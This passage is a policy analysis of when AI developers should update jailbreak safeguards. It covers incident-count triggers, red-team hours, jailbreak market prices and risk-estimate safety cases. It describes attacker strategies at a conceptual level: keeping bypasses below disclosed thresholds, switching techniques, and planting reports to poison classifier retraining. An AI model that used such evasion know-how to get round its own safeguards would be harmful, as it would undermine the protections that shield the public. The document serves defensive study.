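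The result depends heavily on the 40 points that an attacker loses when caught. If a banned user can open a new account in a minute, the loss might be only two points, and the developer would have to review 83% of accounts to make misuse unprofitable. Identity checks may therefore do more to deter misuse than extra reviews. The developer must also keep reviewing accounts when the reviews find nothing. If deterrence works, the review team will never catch anybody, and a manager might cut it to save money, which would make misuse profitable again.

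### Secrecy and accountability

Secrecy and chance work well for account reviews, because these are numerous and a mistaken one does little damage. They are less suitable for emergency updates to the whole model, because customers and regulators have good reason to want to know when the developer must act. A developer with a secret threshold of six incidents could raise it to eight in a week when an update looked expensive, and nobody outside the company would know. Employees could also leak the threshold to attackers while the public remained unaware of it.

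A developer can get most of the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by publishing an outer limit. It could promise to update the model after six confirmed bypasses in a week, and reserve the right to act earlier for undisclosed reasons. Outsiders could hold it to that promise, but an attacker who stopped at five couldn't count on avoiding an update. For random reviews, the developer can publish the rate and let an auditor check that it picks accounts at random. An attacker who knows that the rate is 20% still won't know which accounts the developer will pick.

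### How far a fix reaches

Anthropic's method of retraining a classifier on machine-written variations of a reported jailbreak goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used six known jailbreak strategies and three language models, with each model behind a classifier that checked incoming requests. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy, had another model attempt 1,000 variations per strategy, and retrained the classifier on those variations and harmless questions.

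They then tested the classifier on new attacks that used the same strategies and on altered versions that it had not been trained on. On average, the attackers' success rate fell by 99.6% for the familiar strategies and 93.6% for the altered ones, and refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly. Without the machine-written variations, about 12% of attacks across both tests still succeeded after retraining, compared with 1.3% with the full set. Filters built from text patterns also worked well on familiar attacks but lost more of their effect on altered ones than the classifier did.

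A drop of 93.6% is strong evidence that a fix can work against more than the exact technique reported. However, the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, and nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may design attacks to exploit it. Anthropic's retraining test has the same limitation.

Anthropic expected jailbreaks to continue despite retraining. In 2025 it forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most 10 to 20% of days, or 36 to 73 days a year. At those rates, if each jailbreak stayed available for five days, a new one would appear every 25 to 50 days.

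*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates the classifier it sells to protect other companies' models. Staff confirm a new threat and collect examples, which takes about two hours. Software then writes the training data, checks it and retrains the classifier. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other after the system had failed on it twice.

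The same work suggests that a fix for one threat gives limited help with the next. Ming and colleagues score the classifier out of 100, taking off points both for missing harmful requests and for blocking harmless ones. On the last of six threats they followed in detail, it scored 58 at the start, 69 after fixes for the other five, and 97 after a fix for that threat too. Sangfor's employees helped write this account. The selection of threats also makes fixes look narrower than they are, because a threat that an earlier fix had already stopped would not have been included. Three of the six were new subjects, such as help with gambling, rather than new techniques.

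The most pessimistic evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including some trained on known attacks, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

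These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the 2024 study updated the defence against unchanging attacks, while Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to defences that stayed the same. They also gave the attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how long that would take. A commercial developer can ban accounts and retrain while an attacker is still searching. Sangfor's case comes closest to having both sides adapt, but its records do not show whether attackers changed technique because of a fix. None of these studies measures how soon attackers come back after an update, which is the number a developer most needs here.

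A developer can get a rough answer by asking skilled people to attack each new version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, warns that relying on machine-written tests alone can lead a developer to fit its classifier to a limited set of cases, and concludes that regular human testing remains essential. It also reports that ordinary bugs in the surrounding software allowed effective jailbreaks. Retraining would not have fixed those bugs.

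### From k bypasses to nk

Suppose attackers have n techniques, and the developer fixes a technique after k confirmed bypasses that used it. Suppose too that every fix works perfectly but covers only that technique. The attackers use the first technique until the developer fixes it, then move to the second, and so on. By the time they run out, they have succeeded

n × k

times. With 20 techniques and a threshold of five, that is 100 bypasses, even though the developer saw every one of them and kept to its rule. If it saw only one in 20, the total would be about 2,000.

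Fixes also take time. If attackers succeed r times a day and a fix takes d days after the trigger fires, the total becomes

n × (k + r × d)

With 20 techniques and three bypasses a day, the totals are:

| Threshold per technique | Fix takes 10 days | Fix takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 700 | 160 |
| 1 | 620 | 80 |

When a fix takes ten days, lowering the threshold from five to one prevents only 80 of the 700 bypasses. Fixing each technique in a day prevents 540. A developer with slow repairs should therefore speed them up before debating the threshold.

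Given what Peng and colleagues found about altered versions, it is too pessimistic to assume that each fix covers only one technique. If every fix also blocked one technique that the attackers had not yet used, they would run out of techniques after ten rounds and all these totals would halve. But attackers also keep inventing techniques. With two new ones a month and a threshold of five, they could expect ten bypasses a month indefinitely, plus those that happen while each fix is being prepared.

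Patient attackers could do better still by combining new techniques with structuring. If they use each of the 20 techniques four times and then stop, they achieve 80 bypasses without setting off any trigger. They would have to coordinate and know how the developer distinguishes one technique from another.

### Counting by technique, actor or harm

The nk problem comes from giving each technique its own count. A developer could instead count bypasses by the account or person behind them, or by the kind of harm that they make possible. Suppose a group obtains working attack code 12 times in a week, using four techniques three times each, from six accounts that each succeed twice. The threshold is five:

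| What the developer counts | Highest count | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses per technique | 3 | No |
| Bypasses per account | 2 | No |
| Bypasses that produced attack code | 12 | Yes |

Counting incidents by type of harm makes a threshold harder to evade, because attackers can easily change their technique or account but can't change the harm without giving up their goal. A group that wants attack code, for example, gains nothing from a recipe for a nerve agent. Reviewers also don't have to decide whether two prompts use the same technique.

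A developer can't tell from a harm count what to repair. The 12 bypasses used four techniques, and if the developer retrains the classifier on those four, the group may just switch to a fifth. The count also combines harms caused by unrelated people, so it rises as the model gains users.

A developer can keep all three counts, using the technique count to choose examples for retraining, the account count to choose whom to ban (ideally after linking accounts that share a payment method), and the harm count to judge whether there is an emergency. When the harm count first reaches the threshold, the developer could retrain the model on all the techniques seen so far. If the count reaches the threshold again within a few weeks of that update, the attackers have probably switched to new techniques, and the developer should restrict the capability itself, for example by offering it only to verified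 customers.

### Setting off the trigger on purpose

A rule that forces a developer to act also lets other people force the developer to act. A competitor might trigger the rule to make a rival's model refuse more requests, and a prankster might trigger it for fun. Even an emergency fix made in good faith can block useful work, as the new Fable 5 classifier did with routine coding. If overblocking drives customers away, the developer may later loosen the classifier, which would help the attackers it was meant to stop.

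Invented reports are the easiest to handle. The developer runs the prompt, and if the model refuses every time, the report does not count. Each one still takes up part of an analyst's day, though sending it takes a few minutes at most. Real jailbreaks that someone has saved up are harder. A person who submits six working jailbreaks in one week can set off a weekly trigger even though the danger is the same as a month earlier. All six deserve a fix, but not necessarily an emergency one. The developer can limit this problem by leaving researchers' reports out of the weekly count and handling them according to severity.

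The more serious risk is that planted reports damage the fix. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that as few as 18 planted reports, 1% of the training data, could make a retrained classifier block up to 100% of the targeted harmless questions. Planted reports could also teach the classifier to let harmful requests through. The experiments imitated the retraining process Anthropic has adopted, but on publicly available models, so they do not show that the attack would work on Anthropic's own system.

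Huang and colleagues tested two protections. The first, a language model that screened reports before training, missed about 10% of the planted reports and wrongly rejected about 4% of the genuine ones. In a batch of 200 reports with 18 planted, it would accept about two planted reports and reject seven genuine ones. The second used a model trained to resist manipulation to write the variations. This cut wrongful blocking of legal questions from 98% to zero, but only against fixed attacks. The same model was one of the 12 defences that adaptive attackers broke in 2025.

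The planted reports in these experiments contained real jailbreaks, so checking that a reported jailbreak works would not expose them. The developer also has to inspect the training examples the process produces and test the new classifier before release. Sangfor releases a new version automatically only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one. It also trains each version from the same starting model, so that it can discard a bad one completely. A release test like Sangfor's would catch a classifier that had become much worse overall but might miss a fault confined to one subject. If a targeted subject makes up one in 500 of the harmless test questions, blocking every question on that subject raises the overall error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The developer should therefore compare error rates subject by subject.

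Sangfor also has staff confirm each threat before retraining begins, and Ming and colleagues say the company keeps this step to make the system hard to poison. Its software sends a group of unfamiliar conversations to staff only once the group has at least 30 members. This keeps out isolated oddities, but anyone able to send 30 similar messages can get past it, and staff don't see a real threat until it reaches the same number.

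Whether checking is worth the delay depends on how often the trigger fires without cause. Take the costs from the weekly-count example: $100,000 for an unnecessary update and $50,000 for a week's delay, or about $7,100 a day. If a check takes one day and catches every false alarm, it pays for itself when

f × 100,000 > (1 − f) × 7,100

where f is the share of firings that are false. This holds when f is above about 7%. If a week's delay costs $300,000, the share has to exceed 30%. A two-hour check like Sangfor's would be worthwhile even at that higher cost if more than about 3.5% of firings were false. For the most dangerous capabilities, where even two hours may be too long, the developer can suspend the accounts involved or send the affected kind of request to a weaker model while it checks. It can reverse either measure within minutes if the reports turn out to be false, whereas a classifier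 trained on planted examples may go on blocking legitimate customers until somebody notices.

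## Acting on a risk estimate instead of an incident count

Most of the triggers described so far fire only after attackers have acted and somebody has noticed. A developer can act sooner by paying testers to attack its model, measuring how much effort the safeguards add, and estimating how much harm real attackers could do against the same safeguards. It then acts when the estimate approaches a limit, even if nobody has reported a bypass.

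*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example of this idea. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The paper imagines a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that the safeguarded model adds less expected harm than a threshold, T, which it might measure in deaths or dollars a year.

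Developers' existing safety frameworks usually require certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this approach doesn't measure the risk itself, so a developer can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient.

The safety case follows a process that the UK's AI Security Institute recommends in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards, and collects evidence that they work, partly from outside testers. It also plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can make the evidence out of date. It then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute's later summary, *Making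 safeguard evaluations actionable*, explains that the process still lacked a way to turn test results into a number that a developer could compare with a threshold.

### From evasion time to expected harm

Experts on the chosen type of misuse write a set of requests that an attacker would need the model to answer. A red team, a group paid to attack the system, then tries to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). For each member of the red team, the developer plots how many requests that person has fulfilled after a given number of hours.

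Clymer and colleagues design the test to be easier for the testers than real misuse would be for a novice. Testers can take the requests in any order, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. They earn more if they succeed, and they own no shares in the company. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them instead of banning them, because real bans would keep interrupting the test. It then adds the time a second team needed to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

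The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) gives the share of attempts that last for a time t before the attacker succeeds or gives up, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt of that length succeeds. The integral averages this probability over attempts of all lengths.

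The developer needs three versions of p(t): p_none for attackers without the model, p_pre for attackers who have the model with no safeguards, and p_post for attackers who have the safeguarded model. The harm that the safeguarded model adds is

U = R_post − R_none

In at least one copy of the paper, the formula for R_none contains p_pre. This must be a misprint for p_none, because the paper defines p_none for that case. Safeguards do not make attackers more successful, so with p_pre in the formula, U could never be above zero and the developer would conclude that every model was safe.

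Experts estimate a, D, f and p_none. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate p_pre. The red team's results are needed only for the last curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes r requests at Q a day spends r/Q days making them and another E(r) days getting past the safeguards. Under this equation, the safeguards delay attackers without changing what they can eventually achieve. For example, 90 requests at three a day take 30 days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, an attacker needs 90 days to reach the chance of success that the model without safeguards would have given after 30.

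The model makes several simplifying assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues concede are false. It assumes a fixed number of independent attempts each year. It also assumes that time is the only thing the AI changes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. A developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, though that has its own drawback.

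### A hundred attempts a year

In a hypothetical example, people make 100 attempts a year at some serious kind of misuse. Half give up after a month, while a few persist for a year. As in the calculation above, the safeguards make everything take three times as long.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the model | With the safeguarded model | With a universal jailbreak |
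|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| 12 months | 20 | 5% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Expected successes a year | | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The last column shows the jailbroken model as if it had no safeguards. The jailbroken model's 1% chance after one month is the same as the safeguarded model's chance after three months.

Overall, 1% of attempts succeed without the model, 2% with the safeguarded model and 5% once a universal jailbreak exists. At 100 attempts a year, the model adds one success a year while the safeguards hold and four after they fail. If the developer has set T at two added successes a year, the jailbreak takes the estimate over the limit, even if no attacker has used it and no victim has reported anything.

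The table also shows that more than half of the three extra successes after the jailbreak come from people who try for three months. Before the jailbreak, nearly all of these people failed because getting past the safeguards took longer than they were willing to try. More patient attackers already succeeded fairly often, and the jailbreak helps them less.

### The one-month grace period

The imaginary developer does not release a model whose estimated risk is above T. After release, the red team keeps attacking the model, for months if necessary. If the estimate is on track to exceed T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call this month a grace period and say its length is arbitrary.

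A simulation of a sudden and complete safeguard failure tests whether responding within a month is fast enough. Attempts begin at random times, and on a certain day a universal jailbreak appears. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed that the unsafeguarded model allows. Risk rises gradually because most attempts still need weeks or months of work. With the example settings, it crosses T three months after the jailbreak appears, so a response within one month is fast enough.

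However, the three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's one month begins only once it recognises the danger, so it has about two months to do so. If the jailbreak circulates in a closed forum for ten weeks before the red team hears of it, a developer that then takes the full month will finish after the three months have passed.

The three-month figure also depends on how long attempts take. In the invented example, the estimate rises by a total of three successes a year and reaches T a third of the way through that rise. If it rises evenly over nine months, it reaches T after three months. If attempts are so quick that the whole rise takes nine days, it reaches T after three days, and the developer would spend most of its grace period above the limit.

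That might do little harm if the number of attempts stayed the same. At 100 attempts a year, about eight would fall within the month, and the model would add about 0.3 successes. But the simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which is least plausible when the misuse is quick and the jailbreak is public. If the news attracted 100 attempts in that month, the model would add four successes, twice what T allows for a year.

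Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably could not update its safeguards quickly enough for such harms, and leave the problem open. One answer follows from their reasoning. A developer that can't respond before the harm occurs has to assume before release that its safeguards will fail at some point, and check whether the risk would still stay below T. If not, the developer can offer the capability only to vetted customers, or prepare a switch that restricts access within hours.

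Another reason this method is difficult to apply to cyberattacks is that the red team's requests have to represent the many ways people could cause harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work. If testers can't jailbreak the model for those tasks, they probably can't for the rest, though the developer would have to support that assumption with evidence.

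### Red-team hours as a signal

The hours testers need to find a universal jailbreak are the most direct evidence about evasion time. The developer has to count the hours of all testers, including those who find nothing. Bounty programmes do not always record these hours, but a developer can estimate them from its logs, as Anthropic did for the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

Anthropic's testers spent about 1,736 hours and roughly 198,000 attempts on the final version of those classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One tester, after 30 hours, found a serious vulnerability that got answers to more than five of the questions. By comparison, testers found four universal jailbreaks for an older system, after an average of 27 hours each.

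If testers discover universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, finding none in 1,736 hours implies, with 95% confidence, that each takes at least about 580 hours to find on average. The improvement over the older system is less certain. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on that system. At the same rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none.

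The choice of testers may matter more than the statistics. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts against an intermediate version of the classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools. A developer that used only the bounty results would have overestimated how long a skilled attacker needs to find one.

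The UK institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. That figure is not comparable to the 580 hours, because different testers attacked different companies' models and, as CNAS explains, a stronger attack method came out between the two tests. A developer can learn more by having the same team attack successive models in the same way. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking another model for the same purpose, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new technique.

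A single figure for each model would still be too crude. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biology and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. He calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improve. An attack time of seven hours might therefore represent very different safeguards this year and next.

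The hours a tester needs to find a jailbreak also don't measure the quality of the answers it produces. When Anthropic's researchers applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A jailbreak that takes ten hours to find but leaves the model's abilities intact may be more dangerous than one that takes an hour but weakens them. The safety case accounts for this by grading each answer, so a developer should record the grades along with the hours.

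CNAS has proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet with developers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If developers measured red-team hours the same way and shared them at these meetings, each could see whether only its own model had become easier to attack or a new technique had weakened everyone's.

### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI measures the difficulty in dollars. It built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreaking techniques, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend with it to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results for four models:

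| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The UK institute's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a jailbreak can exist even when the toolkit finds none.

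A developer could put such costs into the risk model by converting them to time. For an attacker who values an hour at $20, $58 is worth about three hours, which would hardly delay a project that takes months. Some of the novices in the safety case, who have up to $30,000, could afford even $14,000, though they would also need a toolkit like FAR.AI's.

FAR.AI points out that the cost of finding a jailbreak differs from the price of buying one. Someone who finds a jailbreak can sell it many times, for much less than it cost to find. A developer could learn something from the market price that it can't learn from its own tests, because the price reflects techniques that attackers have kept to themselves. If the price of a jailbreak for a model falls from $20,000 to $500, more jailbreaks for that model are probably in circulation.

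However, prices are hard to interpret. A jailbreak may become more expensive because demand has risen as the model has become more useful to criminals, even if the safeguards are no better. Sellers can also advertise jailbreaks that don't work. The imaginary developer in the safety case buys jailbreaks when they become cheap enough for a novice, which lets it study and block them. But its purchases may raise the price and encourage people to find more. A market price is therefore better as a reason to investigate than as a direct input to the risk model.

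A model that is easy to jailbreak can also make another company's model look safer. FAR.AI expects attackers to move to a model with weaker safeguards when one refuses them. If an equally capable rival is easy to jailbreak, attackers without the developer's model might already succeed four times a year instead of once. A universal jailbreak of the developer's model would then add only one success a year, and the estimate would stay below T. As with severity scores, the developer can avoid this by counting only what other models do without a jailbreak.

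### Guesses, testers and false alarms

The number of attempts and the damage per success are the weakest inputs, because no test of the AI model can measure them. Murray and colleagues built nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks from similar inputs and asked experts for these numbers. For one of the risk models, nine cybersecurity specialists made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They differed far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than on the probability of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

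Such disagreements can reverse the decision in the invented example, even with identical red team results. If there are 40 attempts a year, the model adds 1.6 successes even after a universal jailbreak, so the estimate never goes over T. With 300 attempts, the model adds three successes while its safeguards are working, so the developer should not have released it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the work on cyberattacks, shows how to keep this uncertainty in the estimate. Each expert gives a range, and a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the harm for each combination. The developer can then act if, say, a quarter of the results are above T.

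A developer can also rely less on guesses by tracking how much the estimate changes. The universal jailbreak raises the added harm from one success to four. That is a fourfold increase whether there are 40 attempts or 300, and however much damage each success causes, because both numbers cancel out of the ratio. A rule that required action whenever the estimate doubled would therefore be much less sensitive to errors in those numbers. It would not show whether the original risk was acceptable, so the developer would still need an absolute limit when deciding whether to release the model.

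Another objection is that red teams may not resemble attackers. Clymer and colleagues answer that professional testers are more competent than the novices in their safety case. This is convincing for novices working alone, but the safety case does not cover anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and an organised group may have more money, time and skill than the testers. Testers also can't legally do everything that criminals do, such as opening accounts with stolen identities, so experts have to guess how much time these methods would save attackers.

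The usual response to uncertainty is to choose cautious values, but the caution compounds when the model multiplies them. Suppose the developer's best estimates are 100 attempts a year and an added chance of success of 1%, and it raises each by half as a precaution. The estimated added harm rises from one success a year to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is above T although nobody has found a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues warn that such estimates may end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Staff who have seen several such alarms may also take the next one less seriously. It would be better to use the best estimate for each input and add a single safety margin at the end, where everyone can see how large it is.

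### Estimates and incident counts compared

The two methods fail in different circumstances:

| | Incident count | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on reporting | High, since a bypass that nobody reports or detects is not counted | Low for techniques that testers can find, but it misses those that only attackers know |
| Robustness to adaptation | Low, since attackers can stay below the threshold or change technique | Higher, but it becomes too low if attackers improve faster than the testers |
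| Ease of audit | An outsider can recount the cases and check how the developer classified them | An outsider can repeat the tests but also has to judge the experts' guesses |

The risk estimate has its clearest advantage when attackers adapt. Attackers can keep an incident count low by hiding, but hiding does not make the red team's work any harder. After a fix, the red team can attack the new version immediately and measure how long it takes to break. An incident count would rise only after attackers had found a new variant of the attack and used it.

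It is easier to hold a developer to an incident count than to a risk estimate. If the developer has promised to act after six confirmed bypasses, an auditor can check whether there were six. With a risk estimate, a developer that wants to avoid an update only has to find an expert who thinks 40 attempts a year is more realistic than 100. To prevent this, the developer could fix the experts' inputs for a year at a time and let only new test results change the estimate. An outside reviewer could then approve the inputs when no particular update was at stake.

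The estimate also costs more to maintain. A count uses reports and monitoring that a large developer needs anyway, but a year-round red team is an additional expense. Bounties can do some of the red team's work. OpenAI set up its bounty for universal biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 to find out whether any existed after the release and to fix them quickly. A smaller developer might test its model every few months instead, but it would have to add the time between tests to its response time.

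### Using the count to correct the estimate

A developer does not have to choose between the two methods, because incidents are evidence about whether the red team has missed something. In the invented example, suppose the red team has found no universal jailbreak, and the developer puts the probability that attackers have one at 10%. The added harm is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 successes a year

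which is below the limit of two. Suppose also that the developer normally sees two bypasses a month, and would expect to see eight if attackers had a universal jailbreak.

The developer then sees six in one month. Under the Poisson formula used earlier for weekly counts, this is about ten times as likely if attackers have a universal jailbreak as if they don't. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the original odds of 1 to 9 by this factor, which gives odds of about 1.1 to 1, or a probability of 53%. The added harm rises to about 2.6 successes a year, and the developer has to act.

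Five bypasses would have raised the probability of a universal jailbreak only to 22% and the added harm to about 1.7. The developer's risk estimate therefore implies a threshold of six bypasses a month, which changes as the red team learns more. If new test results had already raised the probability to 30%, five bypasses would have been enough.

The calculation depends on a stable detection rate. If the developer has just improved its monitoring, it should expect to detect more than two bypasses in a normal month, so six would be weaker evidence. A low count should also reassure the developer less than the formula implies, because attackers with a universal jailbreak may be the best at avoiding detection. A cautious developer could raise its risk estimate after a high count but require new red-team results before lowering it.

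For harms that take only days, the developer should still restrict the capability after a single serious bypass, without waiting for the estimate. The red team could spend the following days finding out how easily others could repeat the bypass, and the developer could use the result to decide whether to restore access.

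## What developers and laws now commit to

Anthropic's current safety policy and 2025 safeguards report do not set a number of bypasses that would require the company to update a model, and neither does OpenAI's public account of how it handles incidents. Both companies instead specify who decides and what they should consider, and occasionally set a deadline. Laws set firmer deadlines, but mostly for reporting incidents to a government.

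### Anthropic's factors, forecasts and deadlines

In 2025 Anthropic explained why it had no numerical target for its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Real-world statistics on such misuse do not exist, so the company thought it could not confidently quantify the risk. Its qualitative standard was to identify the most likely routes to harm and place significant obstacles in them.

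When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it considers four factors before choosing a response and a timetable: how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what resources each possible fix would need, and how much a fix would disrupt legitimate users. Anthropic doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two careful managers could set deadlines weeks apart for the same jailbreak.

The version of Anthropic's scaling policy then in force required the company to specify in advance the evidence that would show its system was operating within the accepted range of risk. Anthropic responded with a list of things to monitor, such as leaked credentials, black markets for jailbreaks, and whether universal jailbreaks were publicly available. It gave a figure only for the last of these, forecasting that such jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. If they were available far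 more often, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice and "consider costly remediations".

This is close to a numerical trigger. The upper end of the forecast is 18 days out of 90, so a promise to restrict access on the 19th would have made it one. Anthropic would also treat a failure of its output classifiers that let harmful answers through as similar to a period with a universal jailbreak, though worse. But it never defined "far more", and it promised only to consider a costly fix. The forecast also covers only jailbreaks that are easy to find on the internet, so a private one could circulate for months without being counted.

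Anthropic's firmest promise in the 2025 report is that the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, will take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic lists possible corrections, including adding layers of defence if there are too many public exploits, but describes them as illustrations rather than commitments.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, does not repeat the 30-day deadline, so it is unclear whether the deadline still binds the company. For chemical and biological misuse, the policy commits Anthropic to keeping classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025. An outsider with access could test this by running the same attacks on both systems, but Anthropic doesn't specify how it will compare them or how quickly it must repair a classifier that falls short.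 Anthropic expects to keep misuse risk low but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers continually adapt.

The policy's table of dangerous capabilities does not cover cyberattacks, so the more relevant commitment for a model like Fable 5 is Anthropic's June 2026 promise of immediate mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which can prevent a weekend delay between a report and the first response. It promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards.

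The public may learn about weakened safeguards only months later. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and it generally discloses important changes to the safeguards described in one report when it publishes the next. A report's cutoff date can be up to 30 days before publication, so if a safeguard weakened just after the cutoff, the public might not hear of it for about seven months. Anthropic publishes an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but a jailbreak of an existing model does not require one.

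The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds and incident plan

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds that trigger specific actions, but they measure what a model can do. A model with "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it specifies adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects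 them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

A jailbreak weakens the safeguards that made a model's release acceptable, but it doesn't move the model across either threshold, because the model is just as capable as before. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions an "ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards", and that reassessment would have to deal with jailbreaks.

The thresholds may change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI may have had good reasons to revise rules written 16 months earlier for weaker models. But a commitment to "halt" at a threshold is weaker than it sounds if the company can rewrite the threshold as its model approaches it.

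In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains to regulators how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. It covers harm on a smaller scale than the Preparedness Framework does. A single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses counts as severe, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

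Under the governance framework, OpenAI may learn of an incident from its monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. It then uses an internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, to determine whether the event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams contain the problem, find the root cause and work on a longer-term solution. The published description of this process gives no incident-count threshold and no deadline for a fix. The internal plan may contain both, but outsiders cannot hold OpenAI to unpublished terms.

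A numeric threshold would fit naturally into the governance framework. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. One condition could be that testers find a universal jailbreak in less than 50 hours. If OpenAI also recorded what it would do in that case and by when, it would have a complete trigger based on the kind of evidence used in a risk estimate.

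OpenAI already has some measurements suitable for setting a threshold. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers, adapting to the defences, tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy without the safeguards. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. A company that ran such a test every month could promise an update whenever the rate rose above, say, 5%. However, it could make the test easier to pass by using weaker attacks.

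OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days, but it excludes jailbreaks from this policy and directs people who find them to other channels.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that the other large American developers published in 2025 also focus on the decision to release a model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provided for reviewing the safety case after release and updating the safeguards if necessary, but it set no number of incidents that would require an update. In Meta's Frontier AI Framework, the strongest measures depended on the model's risk level, with Meta stopping development if the risk was critical and holding back the release if it was high.

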